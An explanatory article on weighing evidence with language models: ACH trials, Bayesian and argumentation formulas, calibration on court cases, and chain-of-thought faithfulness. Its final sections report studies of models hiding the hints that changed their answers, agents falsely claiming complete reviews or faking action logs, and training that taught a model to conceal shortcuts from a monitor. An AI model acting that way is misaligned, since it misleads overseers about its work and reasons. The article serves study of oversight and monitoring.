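Starting from a rival conclusion also helps an investigator decide what to look for. If the owner is innocent, the van may have been somewhere else, and toll records could show where. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method built around comparing rival conclusions, to stop intelligence analysts from favouring evidence for what they already believe. Heuer's own account, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, describes it as a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

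The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The analyst sets aside items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they don't help choose between them. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it. The analyst then checks how far the result depends on a few items and lists future observations that would change it.

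Here is a simple matrix for the warehouse file:

| Evidence | The owner set the fire in person | Somebody else set it | It was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's sighting | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Newspaper story | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Accelerant residue | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent, given the solvents |
| Higher insurance cover | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
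| Toll record | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Inventory of solvents | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| **Items against** | **1** | **2** | **2** |

The matrix makes the toll record hard to overlook, since it is the only item against the first hypothesis. It also shows that, on these ratings, three of the six items don't distinguish between the hypotheses. But the count favours the owner's guilt, because the newspaper's copy of the neighbour's story counts as a second item against both rivals. Without the newspaper, each hypothesis has one item against it. The count also gives the toll record no more weight than the neighbour's story, although the toll record's likelihood ratio is much further from 1. Analysts may weight items by credibility, but the count doesn't adjust for copies or for how probable each hypothesis was at the start.

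Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to receive half a day of training in ACH and use it. Everyone then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 items of evidence and the size of each tribe. The problem gave all the probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best answer.

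| | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |

The first row is encouraging because the trained analysts overlooked less of the evidence they were given. But they were no better at reaching the right answer, and the difference of three percentage points is well within chance. Most of them also departed from the method. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the method requires, and 9 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. They didn't focus on looking for contrary evidence either. Of the future observations they listed, 22 could have confirmed their conclusion, 19 could have disconfirmed it, and 27 could have done either.

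Later trials of the method were no more favourable. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. Product on Purpose's research summary, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, reports that people who used the method were no more coherent in their judgements and were slightly less consistent across equivalent cases. It also describes a 2024 experiment by Dhami and others in which 161 people saw evidence in different layouts. Heuer's layout didn't reduce the tendency to rely on supporting evidence, but a transposed layout, with the hypotheses in rows, did.

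One explanation is that the method addresses the wrong problem. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's own journal, criticizes Heuer's work for treating failures of analysis as psychological bias and not mentioning errors of inference. This fits the British trial, where the trained analysts saw more of the evidence but didn't combine it any better. In a small study described by Dhami and colleagues, about 10 students used a version of ACH that added argument schemes and their critical questions. They covered more of the relevant considerations, but the study doesn't show that their conclusions were more accurate.

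The nearest test with language models is Zhong, Jiang and colleagues' *Before the Action* (2026). Fifteen models proposed explanations for incomplete evidence about accidents, computer failures, company finances and scientific questions, once directly and once with access to 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, including ACH. Another model compared the results in pairs and gave each system a rating. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, with no clear relation to how well the model did without them. In some cases they led models to drop plausible hypotheses too early, which ACH is meant to prevent. The experiment didn't test ACH separately or measure whether models overlooked less evidence, so it remains unclear whether the matrix would help a model find something like the toll record.

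### Too much weight for weak objections

ACH is biased because it counts evidence against a hypothesis and ignores evidence for it. A strong hypothesis with two trivial objections can rank below a weak one that nobody has examined closely. Most of the trained analysts in the British trial avoided this by adding up both kinds of evidence, and Dhami and colleagues think the analysts' version was better than the official one.

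A checker told to find objections can make the same mistake. Suppose it finds an anonymous forum post that puts the owner's van in another town. If the chance of such a post is 1.1% when the van was elsewhere and 1% when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.91 and the van's probability falls from 50% to 48%. A checker that gave the post as much weight as the toll record would lower it to 9%.

Language models give weak sources too much weight. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 switched to the misleading document's false answer on 54% of the tasks it had previously solved, even when that document was a hedged post by an anonymous forum user. When the document was a trade review, it switched on 84%. The forum post was contrary evidence from the agent's point of view, and the agent should have checked it against the records and set it aside. A rule telling agents to defer to any contrary document would make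 them easier to mislead.

SmoothScore's skeptic is told to report a broad range of evidence, including successful alternatives to whatever a claim recommends, so it can find something to report against most claims. This may partly explain why the first annotator rejected 38% of the judge's flags. But the judge doesn't flag everything, since it found no smoothing in 37% of Luna's conclusions on the largest set of questions. The passages that the two agents collected also helped Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports. On an independent set of expert criteria, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points when it revised with the passages and 0.4 without them, while Sonnet 5's rose by 12.0 and 1.1.

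How much an objection should count depends partly on how often the checker objects to sound claims. If a skeptic finds an objection to 95% of overstated claims and 80% of sound ones, finding one has a likelihood ratio of only 1.19. Someone who thought a claim had a 50% chance of being overstated should raise that to 54%. The content of the objection matters much more, particularly whether it would be surprising if the claim were true. A toll record 80 km away would be surprising in that case, so it should count for more than a forum post, which would not.

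## Does formal weighing of evidence improve a language model's verdict?

A method can expose a fault in an argument without being a good way to reach a verdict. Someone who charts the warehouse file will notice that the AI's report left out the toll record, but still has to decide whether the owner set the fire. Some developers want software to make that decision as well. In their approach, a language model gives each item of evidence a number, and a formula combines the numbers into a verdict. The obvious test is whether that verdict is better than the one the same model gives when asked directly.

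### Predicting human-rights judgments

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, ran this test on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the Court found at least one violation, which it did in about 90% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read a sample of 200 cases, half with a violation and half without. Each model gave a probability for the whole case and also scored every paragraph of facts from 0 to 1, according to how strongly it pointed to a violation. Saka then combined the paragraph scores using three formal methods:

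- **Bayesian odds** start from the prior odds and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each paragraph, as if the paragraphs were independent.
- **Belief propagation** passes the scores through a graph that links the outcome to each paragraph, and reduces their influence because paragraphs overlap.
- **Dempster–Shafer theory** lets a paragraph put some of its weight on "violation", some on "no violation" and the rest on "either".

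The table gives two measures. Discrimination is the chance that a random case with a violation gets a higher score than a random case without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the Court found a violation.

| Method | Discrimination, Opus 4.8 | Discrimination, GPT-5.5 | Calibration error, Opus 4.8 | Calibration error, GPT-5.5 |
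|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Combine its paragraph scores formally | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.457 | 0.463 |

The formal methods didn't improve discrimination. Simple word counts, fed through the same formulas, did about as well as either language model (0.831). With only 200 cases, these differences are too small to rank the methods.

The damage to calibration is much larger, and nearly the same for both models. When Saka took a plain average of the same paragraph scores, the error was only 0.160 for Opus and 0.125 for GPT-5.5. So the models had read the facts well enough, and the damage came from the formulas.

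### How support turned into opposition

One case shows what went wrong. An elderly man had a child with a married woman, and the national courts rejected his paternity claim as too late without considering his reasons for the delay. The Court found a violation. Opus thought so too, with a probability of 0.70 for the whole case, and gave the nine paragraphs these scores, listed here from lowest to highest:

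0.56, 0.58, 0.70, 0.70, 0.81, 0.91, 0.92, 0.97, 0.97

All nine are above 0.5, yet the Bayesian formula turned them into a 12% probability of a violation.

The formula's prior was the share of training cases with a violation, 89.8%, which is odds of 0.898/0.102, or 8.8 to 1. It treated each paragraph's score as the probability of a violation after updating that prior on the paragraph. A score of 0.70 is odds of 2.33 to 1, so the paragraph's likelihood ratio was 2.33/8.8 = 0.27, which is evidence *against* a violation. Five of the nine paragraphs scored below 0.898, so they counted against the applicant. The product of the nine ratios was about 1/64, which gave final odds of 8.8 × 1/64, or 0.14 to 1.

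Saka calls this a prior mismatch. Nobody had told Opus that 90% of cases end in a violation, and a score of 0.70 presumably meant that the paragraph favoured one. (Saka writes that the mismatch drags probabilities towards the more common outcome, but in this case it did the opposite.)

Correcting the prior isn't enough. If the formula starts from even odds, each score's odds become its likelihood ratio, and the nine ratios multiply to about 5 million to 1 in favour of a violation. That is far too high, because nine paragraphs of one story aren't nine independent pieces of evidence. Saka's best correction for this overlap was to weaken the combined ratio according to the number of paragraphs. For nine paragraphs, this means taking the cube root, so the combined ratio of 1/64 becomes 1/4 and the probability becomes 69%. A plain average of the scores gives 79%.

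### Dempster–Shafer theory

Dempster–Shafer theory appeals to people who work with evidence because it separates ignorance from doubt. Suppose the neighbour's report puts a weight of 0.6 on "the van was there" and 0.4 on "either", while the toll record puts 0.8 on "it wasn't" and 0.2 on "either". Dempster's rule multiplies the weights for each pair of answers:

- There: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- Not there: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
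- Either: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08
- Contradiction: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

The rule discards the contradiction and divides each of the other three by their sum, 0.52. The result is 0.23 for "there", 0.62 for "not there" and 0.15 for "either".

Dempster's rule is meant for independent evidence, and it can give strange results when sources conflict sharply, as *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) notes. Its result also approaches certainty very quickly as weak evidence accumulates. If twenty paragraphs are each given a weight of 0.2 on "violation" and 0.8 on "either", the combined weight is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, on "either" and about 99% on "violation".

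A typical case in Saka's set has 20 to 25 paragraphs. On all 1,000 cases, using scores from the word counts, Dempster–Shafer's discrimination was 0.541, barely better than guessing, while a plain average reached 0.834. Dempster–Shafer gave a definite answer in only a few cases, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. Saka recommends dropping it. Other rules allow for overlapping evidence. Shao and colleagues list a "cautious rule" under which combining an item with itself changes nothing, but Saka didn't test it.

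### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

Saka found that the scores were more useful for deciding which cases need a lawyer. The method, conformal prediction, uses cases with known outcomes to set a cut-off, then produces a set of possible answers for each new case. At the 90% setting, this set should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, provided the new cases resemble the old ones. The software decides the case if the set contains only one answer, and a lawyer decides if it contains both.

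These are the results at the 90% setting, without Dempster–Shafer. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Source of the score | Would-be errors sent to a lawyer | Cases the software decided | Cases it decided wrongly | Error rate when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, asked directly | 68.5% | 50.6% | 7.3% | 14% |
| Opus 4.8, combined scores | 86.6% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, asked directly | 67.8% | 59.3% | 7.3% | 12% |
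| GPT-5.5, combined scores | 87.2% | 21.6% | 4.3% | 20% |

Combining the scores let fewer errors through, so Saka concludes that it makes the system safer. But the system reduced errors by sending almost four in five cases to a lawyer. When it decided a case itself, it was wrong more often than the model's direct answer.

A tuned version did better. Saka used cases with known results to set a separate threshold for each outcome, keeping the error rate below a target. With a target of 95% accuracy, the software decided 14% of the 1,000 cases and got 96.8% of those right. The untuned version decided 29% and got 85.9% of those right, which is worse than the 89.8% from answering "violation" every time.

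That is a real gain, but it came from measuring errors and choosing thresholds, and formal weighing contributed little. The scores in this test came from word counts, and Saka writes that a plain average would have worked as well as the combined score. Even then, decisions of "no violation" missed their accuracy target in 46% of the trial runs, because there were too few such cases to set the threshold reliably.

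The right threshold for letting the software decide a case depends on how much a wrong decision costs compared with a lawyer's review. If it costs 20 times as much, the software should decide only when the chance of error is below 1 in 20. This rule works only if the stated probabilities are accurate, so poor calibration is a bigger problem here than when the software simply ranks cases.

### Arguments with numerical strengths

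Probabilities aren't the only way to compute a verdict. The grounded extension accepts or rejects whole arguments, but a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* gives each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1 and records which arguments support or attack which. A rule then works out the final strengths. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, set out the most common rule, called DF-QuAD. It first combines the attackers, whose strengths are a₁, a₂ and so on, into a single number:

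A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

It combines the supporters into S in the same way. If the argument's own starting strength is b, its final strength is:

- b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A
- b − b(A − S) if A is larger

For example, the claim that the van was at the warehouse starts with a neutral strength of 0.5. The neighbour's report supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the toll record attacks it with a strength of 0.9.

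| Arguments entered | S | A | Final strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour and toll record | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus the newspaper's copy of the neighbour (0.8) | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Neighbour and toll record, plus a report that the toll clock was wrong (0.6) | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

In the last row, the clock report first weakens the toll record from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.36. The middle row shows that double counting is a danger here too. These systems usually accept a claim at 0.5 or above, so counting the newspaper's copy as separate evidence would be enough to reverse the verdict.

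### Predicting who won a debate

ArgLLM, which Freedman and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this to language models. The model writes arguments for and against a claim, then rates each one. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength from these ratings, and the answer is "true" if that strength is at least 0.5.

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested ArgLLM on 2,186 questions from six collections of debates. Most were about who had won, such as whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case or which side of a public debate gained more audience support. The researchers also built their own version of ArgLLM for debates. It writes arguments from each speaker's point of view, rates each argument separately from its link to the claim, and takes the claim's starting strength from a "decision model", which returns a probability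 for each possible answer instead of writing text.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one layer of arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.6% |
| Ask the language model directly | 74.4% |
| Majority vote of five direct answers | 76.4% |
| Ask the decision model directly | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' version, two layers | 78.4% |

ArgLLM made the model's answers much worse. The new version did best, and Han and colleagues removed parts of it to see which ones caused the improvement.

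| Claim's starting strength | Arguments and links rated separately? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision model's probability | Yes | 78.4% |
| Decision model's probability | No | 76.7% |
| Neutral (0.5) | Yes | 74.8% |
| Neutral (0.5) | No | 72.4% |

The starting strength mattered most. Without it, weighing the arguments was hardly better than asking the language model directly. The decision model was right 77.0% of the time on its own, and the arguments raised that by 1.4 points, or about 31 questions out of 2,186. They helped most when the decision model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

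In one debate, the arguments did change a wrong answer to a right one. The motion was to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, and the side in favour won over more of the audience. The decision model had given it a 38.5% chance of doing so. Two of the generated arguments were that the opponents' emotional stories might not convert anyone still undecided. These weakened the case against and raised the final strength to 0.53.

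In one comparison by Han and colleagues, the DF-QuAD formula was right 78.4% of the time, while the language model's own verdict was right 75.1% of the time. Both used the same arguments, ratings and starting probability. But a bad argument can win a debate, so even a perfect score on these questions wouldn't show that a method weighs evidence well.

Other studies suggest that the starting strength helps only if it reflects the case at hand. Ng, Jiang and colleagues' *MArgE* (2025) used small models from 2024 to check factual claims, and accuracy rose by about 13 points when a stronger model rated the claim as well as the arguments. But in Dejl and colleagues' test on treatments for brain tumours, the model rated each treatment in general before it saw the patient, and systems that used those ratings mostly did worse than those that started from 0.5. The best argument-based version roughly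 tied with asking the model directly, but it used far less computation because it built the arguments once and reused them for all 360 invented patients.

### Leaving the verdict to the model

Han and colleagues also tried using argumentation in a smaller role, to help check facts against retrieved documents. The software finds pairs of documents that contradict each other and records an attack from the more credible one on the other. The language model then receives each document's credibility and a list of the documents in the grounded extension, and it decides the verdict.

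One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. The model first answered yes. One news report's headline described a burn, but according to its text, vomiting caused the tear. After the model was given the credibility scores and the list of accepted documents, it correctly answered no.

On that collection of questions, with ten documents each, the method raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%. Providing the list of accepted documents without the credibility scores lowered accuracy to 76.7%. The list often added no information, because the grounded extension accepted every document for 73% to 94% of the questions, depending on the collection.

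On another collection, with five documents per question, applying the method to every question reduced accuracy from 84.4% to 81.0%. Applying it only when the grounded extension had rejected a document raised accuracy to 87.5%. Argumentation seems most useful when the documents conflict. On all three collections, ArgRAG, an earlier method in which the formula gives the verdict, did worse than the model reading the documents directly.

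### Can a language model supply the probabilities?

A Bayesian network for a real case needs probabilities that nobody has measured, and a language model will produce them on request. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and other models of that period the variables and arrows of 80 published networks and had them fill in the probability tables. Most of the models came closer to the published probabilities than a table that treats every outcome as equally likely. Models trained to reason at length did no better than ordinary ones.

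The estimates were most useful as a starting point to be combined with a small amount of real data. Nafar and colleagues treat the model's estimate as a number of imaginary observations and add the real ones. Suppose a model estimates that a witness on a dark street mistakes one van for another 20% of the time, and a test on the street finds 6 mistakes in 10 tries. If the model's estimate counts as 10 observations, the combined estimate is (10 × 0.2 + 6)/(10 + 10) = 40%. Across the 80 networks, GPT-4o's estimates plus three observations did better than thirty observations alone.

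A network can also improve a weak model's answers. In *ANCHOR*, Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model list factors that bear on a question and estimate how strongly each favours one answer. They then combined the estimates with two Bayesian models, one of which allows for related factors. Both start from even odds, which avoids Saka's mismatch. With Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, this method did better than the same model's direct answers on all six sets of questions, though four of the gains were about two points or less. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, did better than ANCHOR on two of the sets when it answered directly.

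Forecasting is a stricter test because the outcome eventually becomes known. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compares an agent that revises its own probability after each search with several versions that apply Bayes' rule to the same search results. For the Bayesian versions, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating and divided the first by the second, so ratings of 7 and 4 give a likelihood ratio of 7.5/4.5 = 1.67. Murphy then moved every ratio closer to 1 to allow for overlapping evidence, and in the best version 1.67 became about 1.2.

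On a scale where 100 is perfect and constant forecasts of 50% score 50, the agent's own revisions scored 70.4 and the best Bayesian version scored 65.7. Forecasts that ignored the search results scored 63.1. Murphy used the same 80 questions to choose how much to weaken the ratios, which should have raised the Bayesian versions' scores, but they still scored below the agent's own revisions. Asking the model for the ratio directly scored lower still, because its ratios were too extreme and often moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

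Extreme answers are a particular problem for Bayes' rule. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a psychology experiment with GPT-4o and a Claude model. In one part, 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite. A ratio is infinite when the evidence has zero probability under the rival hypothesis. Multiplying by it makes a conclusion certain, and no finite amount of later evidence can change that. A prior of 100% has the same effect. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that supporting evidence then cannot raise the probability, and cites earlier work in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%.

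### Calculating first and explaining afterwards

When the numbers are already available, software can do the arithmetic and a language model can write the explanation. In Keppens's experiment, this eliminated GPT-5.4's numerical errors. Keppens also assessed how well the model explained the results.

One of the four networks models a juror who learns, after the jury has acquitted a defendant, that the defendant has committed earlier offences. Surprisingly, this news is evidence of innocence in the network, with a likelihood ratio for guilt of 0.66. Guilty people mostly face charges because there is hard evidence against them, whereas an innocent person is more likely to face charges if they have a record. In 4 of 100 runs without the calculated results, GPT-5.4 gave a ratio of about 1.21, which would make the record evidence of guilt.

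When Keppens gave GPT-5.4 the calculated results, its explanation was correct but shallow. It reported that a record was more probable for an innocent defendant (16.7%) than for a guilty one (11.0%), but didn't make clear why. When Keppens also supplied figures showing how each part of the network affected its neighbours, GPT-5.4 often did explain why. It also avoided the prosecutor's fallacy when Keppens tried to lead it into misreading a ratio of 18. It replied that the evidence was 18 times more likely if the suspect was guilty, not that the suspect was 18 times more likely to be guilty given the evidence.

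This was a small qualitative study of one model, and Keppens didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone reason better. A clear explanation of a network built on bad guesses could even do harm by making the guesses more persuasive.

### Are the formulas at fault, or the numbers?

These results may mean that formal weighing adds little for a strong model, which has already weighed the evidence while reading it. They may instead mean that the formulas are sound and fail only when someone enters bad estimates or treats overlapping evidence as independent.

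The second reading explains the worst failures well. In the paternity case, the same nine scores gave a probability of 12%, 69% or almost exactly 100%, depending only on the prior and the allowance for overlap. Better inputs also helped ANCHOR. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the model's estimates with cruder ones based on frequencies, ANCHOR's score for judging which of two facts gives stronger support fell from 0.60 to 0.48.

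But repairing the inputs has mostly made the formulas only as good as a direct answer, and seldom much better. Saka's repaired scores separated the cases no better than GPT-5.5 did alone, and Murphy's adjustment for overlap left a gap of almost five points. The clearest gains came from weaker models or from questions on which the model was unsure. Even with perfect inputs, the formulas may help little, because the strongest models in Shao and colleagues' experiment almost always reached the exact answer when the prompt stated every number they needed.

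If someone has measured the numbers used to weigh the evidence, as with the rarity of a DNA profile, software should do the calculation, because it will get the same right answer every time. Before relying on a calculation that uses a language model's guesses, a developer should check that its result is more accurate than the model's direct answer on cases with known outcomes.

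## Does it matter if the stated reasons are not the real ones?

Suppose the insurer's email requesting the warehouse investigation mentioned its suspicions about the owner. The AI adopted the suspicion, found four items of evidence for it, and left the email out of its report. Checking the argument would cover the four items but not the email. Finding out whether the email influenced the conclusion requires experiments on the model.

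### Planting a hint

In the usual experiment, researchers give the model a reason to change its answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions that reason. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, they take questions the model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and ask again. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

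The hints can be blunt. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses hints such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and a message telling the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same types of hint on 12 open models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

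These rates depend heavily on how the cases are classified. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases from that study. The first searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second did the same search, then passed the cases without a match to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer or only mentioned it.

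| Share of cases classed as faithful | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Hints that appeal to someone's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |

Qwen ranks first of the 12 models when the panel judges and seventh when Sonnet does, while OLMo rises from ninth to third. The two judges differ most on hints about someone's opinion. The panel accepted 883 of those cases that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only 2 that the panel rejected. A model might note that a professor favours C and then argue for C on other grounds, without admitting that the professor's opinion influenced it. Mentioning the opinion still tells a reader what to be suspicious of, but it doesn't explain why the model chose C.

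People who read only the final answer see fewer acknowledgements. Using a keyword count, *Lie to Me* found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their answers.

A switched answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the switch, either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Repeating each question without the hint would show how often that happens.

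### Removing steps from the reasoning

Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On school mathematics, this changed the answer 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On medical questions, it changed Opus's answer less than 2% of the time. They call reasoning that makes so little difference "decorative".

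That reading of the low figures is too harsh. A good argument often survives the loss of one piece of evidence, and deleting the newspaper story from the warehouse report shouldn't change anyone's verdict. A model that still has the question can also work out the missing step again. Basu and Chakraborty's results fit this explanation. Removing a step changed Claude's answer 3% of the time when a review contained a single clue to the writer's opinion, and 35% of the time when the review mixed praise with criticism.

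Another model, Kimi-K2.5, solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet removing any one step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The reasoning as a whole helped the model solve the problems, but its answers rarely depended on any single step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task.

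A model could also hide information in its exact choice of words. Researchers test for this by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model does worse. Davies and Bearman (2026) argue in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that no single test covers every way reasoning can be unfaithful, and that developers should report several.

None of the three leading developers does so yet. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models, and Google doesn't systematically report on faithfulness. The developers use different tests, so these findings don't show whose models are most faithful.

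### When the report misdescribes what the agent did

An agent can also give a false account of its own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within each model's limits. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's log contained even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs.

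The table shows what the agents reported after those incomplete reviews, with some models grouped together.

| Models | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (three models) | 219 of 300 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 | 189 of 300 | 65.1% | 7.9% | 27.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
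| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Four open models | 244 of 400 | 61.5% | 13.5% | 25.0% |

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The study used only five tasks, all designed to be demanding, so the rates may be lower in easier work.

The agent's account of its search is often part of the evidence. Suppose the warehouse report had said that the agent looked for toll records and found none. With the numbers used earlier, that statement, if honest, would raise the probability that the van was there from 50% to 66%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent never looked and would have written the same sentence anyway. The likelihood ratio then falls from 1.9 to (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.3, and the probability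 rises only to 57%.

A false description can mislead even someone who is looking for cheating. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts. When graders marked some solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected the graders, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. In fact the model had misstated numbers in its own code, and the differences mattered. (This was a quick and tentative test.)

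These faults are easier to find than unfaithful reasoning because the checker can compare the report with a log of what the agent did. But the agent must not be able to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of a hacking incident in which at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence that agents had faked records of their actions.

### The comparison with a judge's reasons

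Appeal courts offer an answer to the worry about hidden causes. They generally ask whether a judge's written reasons justify the ruling, given the law and the evidence, rather than what first made the judge lean that way. The judge may have begun with a hunch about a witness, but the ruling stands if the reasons are good enough. On this view, a well-supported report on the fire is no worse for having started from the insurer's suspicion.

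It doesn't matter whether the stated reasons are the real ones when the reader can check everything that the conclusion depends on. If every step of a mathematical proof is valid, it makes no difference how anyone found it. Similarly, someone with the full warehouse file can read the toll record and the inventory, whatever prompted the AI to leave them out.

But courts don't rely on written reasons alone. Both sides have usually had a chance to present evidence, so the losing side can point out what the judge ignored. Judges must also step aside if they have a financial interest in the result, however good their reasons are. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, owned shares in a canal company and ruled in its favour. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside his ruling because of the shares, though the Lords didn't believe they had influenced him.

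When a reader has only the AI's report, the real reason for its conclusion matters because it may have determined which evidence the reader sees. Suppose an impartial investigator would produce a report this convincing 90% of the time if the owner was guilty and 20% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5, and the report raises the probability of guilt from 12.5% to 39%. An investigator determined to blame the owner could find something suspicious in most files, and might produce an equally convincing report 90% of the time if the owner was guilty and 80% of the time if not. The ratio is then 1.125, and the probability rises only to 14%, even if the two reports are word for word the same.

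The hidden cause of a conclusion also matters for predicting what the AI will do next. If the AI tends to blame whoever the client suspects, an insurer that uses it on a thousand fires will find that most of its reports confirm the insurer's suspicions. The insurer couldn't detect this tendency from a single report, even one with a good argument about the owner's van.

Still, models' explanations carry some information about their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much better other models predict a model's behaviour when they can read its explanations. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions but left the rest wrong.

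### What if developers train models to pass the check?

A developer with a good check on reports may want to reward models for passing it. But a model may then learn to avoid whatever the check detects without correcting the underlying fault.

Google came across an example by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way to score well in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in an online post. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

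- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the wording would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

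Models can also leave out their real reasons when there is no such penalty. Young's *Lie to Me* describes an experiment from Anthropic's 2025 research in which training increased the models' use of hints, but the models mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time.

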